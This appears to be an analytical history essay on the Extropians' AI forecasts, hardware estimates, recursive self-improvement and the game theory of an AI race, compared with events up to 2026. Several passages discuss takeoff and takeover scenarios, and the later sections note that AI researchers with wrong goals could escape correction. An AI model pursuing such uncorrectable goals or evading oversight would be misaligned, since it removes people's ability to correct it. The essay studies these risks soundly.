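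The political inheritance is harder to show than the personal links. The Extropians were mostly libertarian, and Thiel's politics would have fitted in well. But TIME describes Suleyman as a progressive activist, and Hassabis bargained with Google for a committee to oversee his company's technology and now calls for "smart regulation". Treating the movements as one bundle also hides how they changed. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces a shift in transhumanist thought from hopes of boundless expansion to fear of existential threats. Yudkowsky's views changed in much the same way, and his writings now serve mainly as a case against building superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, call him the central figure of the AI safety community.

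Thiel has split with Yudkowsky as well. He now sees people like Yudkowsky as candidates for the Antichrist, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

### Four old participants in 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More, another regular on the Extropians list, held a public discussion online. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views" and promised that they wouldn't aim for consensus. Her Human+ AI Project, which hosted the event, was not neutral, since it criticises Yudkowsky on its page for treating speculation as prediction and for ignoring the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. The fullest report, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), is by a self-declared transhumanist.

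Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He argued that today's language models are "black boxes" because nobody can inspect them well enough to know why they act as they do. He regards Friendly AI as a failed project because it was meant for programs with a clean design that people could understand. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in any country that broke it. In 1999 he had planned to move his own AI project from country to country to escape regulation.

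More replied that people are already dying of old age, which AI might prevent, and he counted those deaths as a harm of stopping. In Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, he also asks why AIs with different training and starting points should all turn against humans, and warns that a worldwide ban would need an authoritarian government to enforce it. Sandberg took a position between them, accepting that the danger was real but hoping that several imperfect safeguards, each covering gaps in the others, would be enough. Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI and to give some weight to the machines' preferences.

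Yudkowsky and Sandberg each thought he might have invented the story of the AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom made famous. Since the two can't settle who thought of their circle's best-known example, historians should be cautious about any one person's memory of an introduction at a conference.

Yudkowsky had partly reversed his position on routes to superintelligence. In 1998 he had dismissed enhanced humans as too slow to matter. He now had "some hope" for them, according to the summary, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way as they become more intelligent. He was also open to having a hundred very cautious uploads modify one member of the group at a time and watch for changes. Sandberg still favoured uploading and thought that cheaper computing would make it easier.

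Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That fits his dispute with More about whether different AIs would all become hostile. It fits their dispute about a ban less well, because two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about how much freedom or how many years of medical progress to give up in order to reduce it.

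## How the forecasts and arguments compare with events

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates that people could check.

Two other forecasters based their predictions on estimates of the brain's computing power. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap computers to be powerful enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

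In 1995, Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others also gave dates in *Extropy* magazine for such things as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduces a retrospective on these forecasts. Drexler did worst of the seven, according to a reader's comment on the forum post *how and why to read drexler on ai*.

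| Who and when | Claim | Method | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trend | Four years left |
| Drexler, 1995 | Complete nanotechnology, uploads and the revival of frozen people by 2026 | Personal estimate | Wrong on all three |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers equal to a brain between 2004 and 2024, and a case for superintelligence by 2033 | Brain operations and Moore's law | Supercomputers passed the low estimate by 2005; superintelligence not yet due |
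| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers equal to a brain in the 2020s | Brain operations and Moore's law | Three years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Transhuman AI within five years, given a Manhattan Project and a computer equal to a brain | Confidence in his own design | Untested |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | Deadline for beating nanotechnology | Missed |
| Hanson, 2000 | Next jump in economic growth in 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2120 | Timing of past jumps | Not yet due |
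| Yudkowsky, 2001 (attributed) | Seed AI takes off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Guess about his own project | Wrong |

*The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as a target rather than a forecast, and the target was missed. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. When he announced the document, he added that the date assumed work would start soon. The industry he wanted never formed, so the missed deadline is little evidence of what that industry could have built. Others on the lists used similar dates. In *The next 100 months*, a fictional scenario, the Singularity Institute starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power that the whole world donates to charity on the eighth of each month.

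The 2001 guess is a genuine forecast, but people mostly know it secondhand. Some who quote it cite *Creating Friendly AI*, but that attribution is less secure than the dates in the Plan. Yudkowsky reportedly explained elsewhere that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until any date outside it seemed unlikely. If so, he was badly overconfident, because even the wider range ended without a seed AI. On his website, he later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

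Drexler's errors also weaken other people's forecasts. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his case for "fast infrastructures" relied on Drexler, and he later chose the Plan's 2010 deadline so as to finish before nanotechnology arrived. Sixteen years after that deadline, nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler proposed. This removes the original reason for hurrying and the main support for the forecast of a takeoff that transforms the physical world within hours.

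The dates forecast on the lists were unusual. In a 2005 survey described by AI Impacts, 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to a human brain. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge kept to his original schedule. Neither date has arrived, but opinion seems to have moved towards Vinge's. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports that he finds it very hard to name a task that AI researchers would now confidently say will stay out of AI's reach for long.

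Agreement among the early forecasters shouldn't count for much. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts and found that about 70 per cent of those it collected came from three categories, one of them a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s. Bostrom, for example, used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in his paper and thanked Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and McCluskey for their comments.

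### From brain operations to dates

Bostrom and Moravec both estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, and then how long computers would take to become that fast.

Bostrom got his higher estimate by counting signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains 5 bits, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate one another's processing.

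Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that robot vision programs imitated best. Those programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

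Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of this, so the check shows only that his estimate isn't absurd.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The first two rows of the table give Bostrom's dates for supercomputers. The last row applies his method to a figure he added in 2005 for simulating a brain in the detail planned by Blue Brain. Blue Brain was a Swiss project with IBM to build a software replica of a small piece of cortex.

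| Operations per second needed | Doublings after 1997 | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (from the retina) | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (from synapses) | 17 | 2015 | 2024 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (Blue Brain's level of detail) | 24 | 2022 | 2033 |

The highest figure is 200,000 times the lowest, but if computing power doubles every year, the difference adds only 18 years to the forecast. Exponential growth therefore made the forecasts look more precise than anyone's knowledge of the brain justified. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

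Moravec's date was later because he asked when such a computer would be cheap. He doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". A few years later, Bostrom wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that a good personal computer ran about a billion instructions a second and the best supercomputer ran ten thousand times as many. Closing a gap that size takes about 13 doublings in speed, or 13 to 20 years.

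The hardware forecast was accurate at its lower end. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for a brain. But he wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had outlined only the case *for* superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50 per cent.

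Moravec had been revising his forecasts for even longer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations a second and thought a project on the scale of Apollo could match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s nobody had started such a project, so he changed his forecast to about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate of the brain's power to 10¹³ operations a second and predicted a $10,000 machine that could match it by 2020 or 2030. Data from the 1990s led him to raise the estimate to 10¹⁴ and predict a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

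His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold in about twenty years. The date he forecast also depended on how much he expected people to spend, which no one can predict from a chart of computing costs.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied in effect that AI had stagnated because researchers' computers had stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, and that machines began to read text and recognise speech once researchers had faster computers. A critic objected that many AI researchers had avoided those problems because they knew their computers were too slow. That makes Moravec's examples a biased sample. The critic also asked whether Moravec would want to give supercomputers to a few researchers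 and fire the rest.

The suggestion that seemed absurd now looks less so. Conitzer stresses that a modern language model's ability depends heavily on the scale of its training, and researchers at the companies that build the best models have far more computing power than outsiders. This supports Moravec's side of the argument, although fast hardware was clearly not enough in 2005.

### Learning in place of programming

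Most people on the lists expected programmers to design a mind. Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of brilliant coding, not just "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". That phrase roughly describes how companies build AI now. They choose a fairly simple neural network and a learning rule, then train the network on an enormous number of examples.

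A few participants and people they read expected AI to advance through systems that learn. Bostrom thought Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts, was unlikely to convince a sceptic that superintelligence was near. He preferred networks that learned from experience as a child does, and cited studies of brain injuries to argue that most of the cortex starts out flexible, without built-in abilities. He also cited an experiment in which the auditory cortex of ferrets became sensitive to visual features after receiving signals from their eyes.

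But Bostrom was wrong about the method. He thought backpropagation, a way of working out how to change each connection to reduce a network's errors, worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He expected neuroscience to supply better learning rules within about fifteen years, by 2012. His date was good, since AlexNet won attention for neural networks that year, but AlexNet used backpropagation on a larger scale than he thought would work well.

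Moravec came closer to describing the present industry. He observed that as computers grew faster, learning programs adjusted their many settings better than overburdened programmers could. He predicted that large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in its robots, would learn from huge sets of examples, and that the manufacturer would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Hibbard and Vinge were also exceptions. Hibbard thought intelligence was essentially reinforcement learning, and Vinge had named a turn to unpredictable, biological methods of programming as a sign that a singularity was coming.

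Trained networks change the argument for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky's seed AI would rewrite its own source code at machine speed. A network's abilities lie mostly in numbers that nobody can yet read as a design, so the usual way to get a much better system is to train a new one. If training takes months, each round of improvement does too, and even a high ratio of gains from one round to the next would produce a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky imagined. An AI that discovered a much more efficient training method could shorten the rounds. Trained networks also support John Clark's point that machines can pass on everything they have learned, because a company can copy a network as easily as any other file.

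### Profit, programming and leads

In 2004 Corwin expected AI to make money for a while before it changed everything else, but Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might prevent or shorten that period. So far, revenue from tools such as Claude Code fits Corwin's forecast better, and Conitzer thinks some AI companies are likely to go public soon at extremely high valuations.

Yudkowsky's argument, however, was about what happens after an AI can improve itself, so sales before then can't test it. Corwin had also expected the first profitable systems to be at the level of a simple animal, which would have left plenty of time before they could do AI research. Instead, one of the best-selling products writes programs, the ability that Yudkowsky thought would start a takeoff. We can't tell from revenue figures whether the profitable period will last for decades or end soon.

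Yudkowsky's fear about investors has become more relevant because investors can now back recursive self-improvement directly. Conitzer names one company, Recursive, that is entirely committed to it and promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website. He also lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as being in the same business. The existence of these four companies doesn't show that their researchers neglect safety, but commercial pressure no longer pushes every AI company towards narrow products, as it pushed Webmind and Voss's firm.

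Programming became an early market for AI, as Yudkowsky had planned, but his reason for calling source code "the natural domain of AI" is harder to confirm. He expected programmers to build a special module for perceiving code, whereas language models learned to program from text people had written, much as they learned to write essays. Language models may also do well at programming because a computer can test a program automatically, which gives a learning system clear feedback.

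The evidence on whether one project can keep a lead mostly supports Hanson. DeepMind set out to build general AI in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded, but it has had competitors. People also carry knowledge between companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Conitzer describes an informal experiment that bears on how far ideas have leaked. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch with the computing power available to it. He didn't explain how, and the AI completed the job after that single request. The new model wasn't very good, which didn't surprise him, given its size. The general recipe for a language model is therefore available to anyone, but not everyone has the computing power to make a very good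 one.

This lead differs from the one Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. A company with more chips than its rivals bought them from the world economy, as Hanson expected, and its rivals can try to buy more too. Yudkowsky thought a project would win through a better design that it had no reason to share. He could point out that outsiders don't see the most capable models inside the companies, so the real lead may be larger than it looks. More importantly, both men would expect leads to be modest while self-improvement is weak. They disagreed about what would happen once it became strong, and the industry's history so far can't settle that.

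### AI in AI research

Conitzer asks whether "recursive self-improvement" should cover AI and people sharing the work on the next model, with AI making development much faster. It seems to him that this is already happening. If the term instead requires an AI to create a significantly more capable successor by itself, he finds it unclear how much the existing evidence supports it.

In Conitzer's experiment, the AI trained a small language model. He then asked it to improve the result, and it tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success. This did not complete Good's loop, because the model was much weaker than the AI that built it. The experiment mainly shows that AI can now carry out many of the steps automatically.

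Conitzer adds that AI has come up with new research ideas in other fields, including an example he saw himself in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory. He notes that researchers can stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. Clark had similarly suggested in 1998 that machines might find small insights at an enormously higher rate. An AI that makes thousands of small trials wouldn't need the "big wins" on which Yudkowsky's argument depended, but each trial would still need computing power, which could limit the rate.

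The present arrangement most resembles Clemmensen's partnership of a person and a computer. He expected the partnership to start a runaway process within hours. That hasn't happened, possibly because the person doesn't get any faster. Sullivan would say that engineers have been in such a loop for decades and that it produces ordinary exponential growth.

Both explanations are consistent with what outsiders can see. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, and whether that contribution is growing. The companies hold much of this information. Conitzer accepts that people should be sceptical of a company's claims, especially before it sells shares, but he doubts that many firms would advertise by explaining how much harm their product could do.

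A forecast by Anthropic supports Hanson's separate claim that inputs other than intelligence would limit growth. Conitzer quotes the company's 2026 post "When AI Builds Itself", which argues that recursive improvement alone wouldn't immediately change how industry produces things or how markets work. For example, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use without waiting. Anthropic takes this view even though it is trying to build such systems. But this is still a forecast, and Yudkowsky had expected superintelligence to get around slow human institutions by building its own technology.

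### Starting a race and predicting the result

In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others produced a long one, which included better protection against hacking, the AI not taking over most of the universe with space probes, and a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI good for humanity.

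Some people at the meeting described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started but each company or country does better by starting. Others disagreed. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Each of two companies values a world without superintelligence at 50, a superintelligence it controls at 100, one its rival controls at 20 and a disaster at 0. If both start, they are equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is the same whether one starts or both do.

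| Risk of disaster | A company's choice | Value if its rival waits | Value if its rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Wait | 50 | 14 |
| 30% | Start | 70 | 42 |
| 70% | Wait | 50 | 6 |
| 70% | Start | 30 | 18 |

At a 30 per cent risk, each company does better by starting, whether or not its rival does, although both would prefer that neither did. Only an enforced agreement could stop them. At 70 per cent, a company wants to wait as long as it is confident that its rival will too, so reliable inspection might be enough to prevent both from starting. Yudkowsky assumed in 1999 that somebody would always go ahead. That assumption is much more likely to hold when people think the risk is low, so the dispute over a ban is partly about how dangerous the technology is.

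Conitzer also discusses a popular plan to have AI do the research on keeping more advanced AI safe. In 2003, Hibbard similarly expected safe AIs to design more intelligent ones and check one another's work. Conitzer calls full automation of this research a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI researcher would be the last such work that people did. If they got its goals wrong, nobody could correct them. He adds that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. This supports Yudkowsky's warning to Hibbard about failures that nobody would think of in time, although people survived these failures and could study them.

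The members of Conitzer's group disagreed mainly because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that stayed largely in the digital world. Others pictured AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. The most extreme possibility was an AI that understood the world through concepts humans couldn't grasp. Conitzer says that asking people for their opinion in that case would be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

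The Extropians had the same argument in 1998, using insects, chimpanzees and children as examples. Finney answered that a simple creature can predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to it. Conitzer would reply that prediction is not enough. He imagines an alien that can calculate the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but has no intuition for the subject, and so never thinks of the wheel. People might likewise predict how a superintelligence would respond in every situation they thought to ask about, and still miss what it could build.
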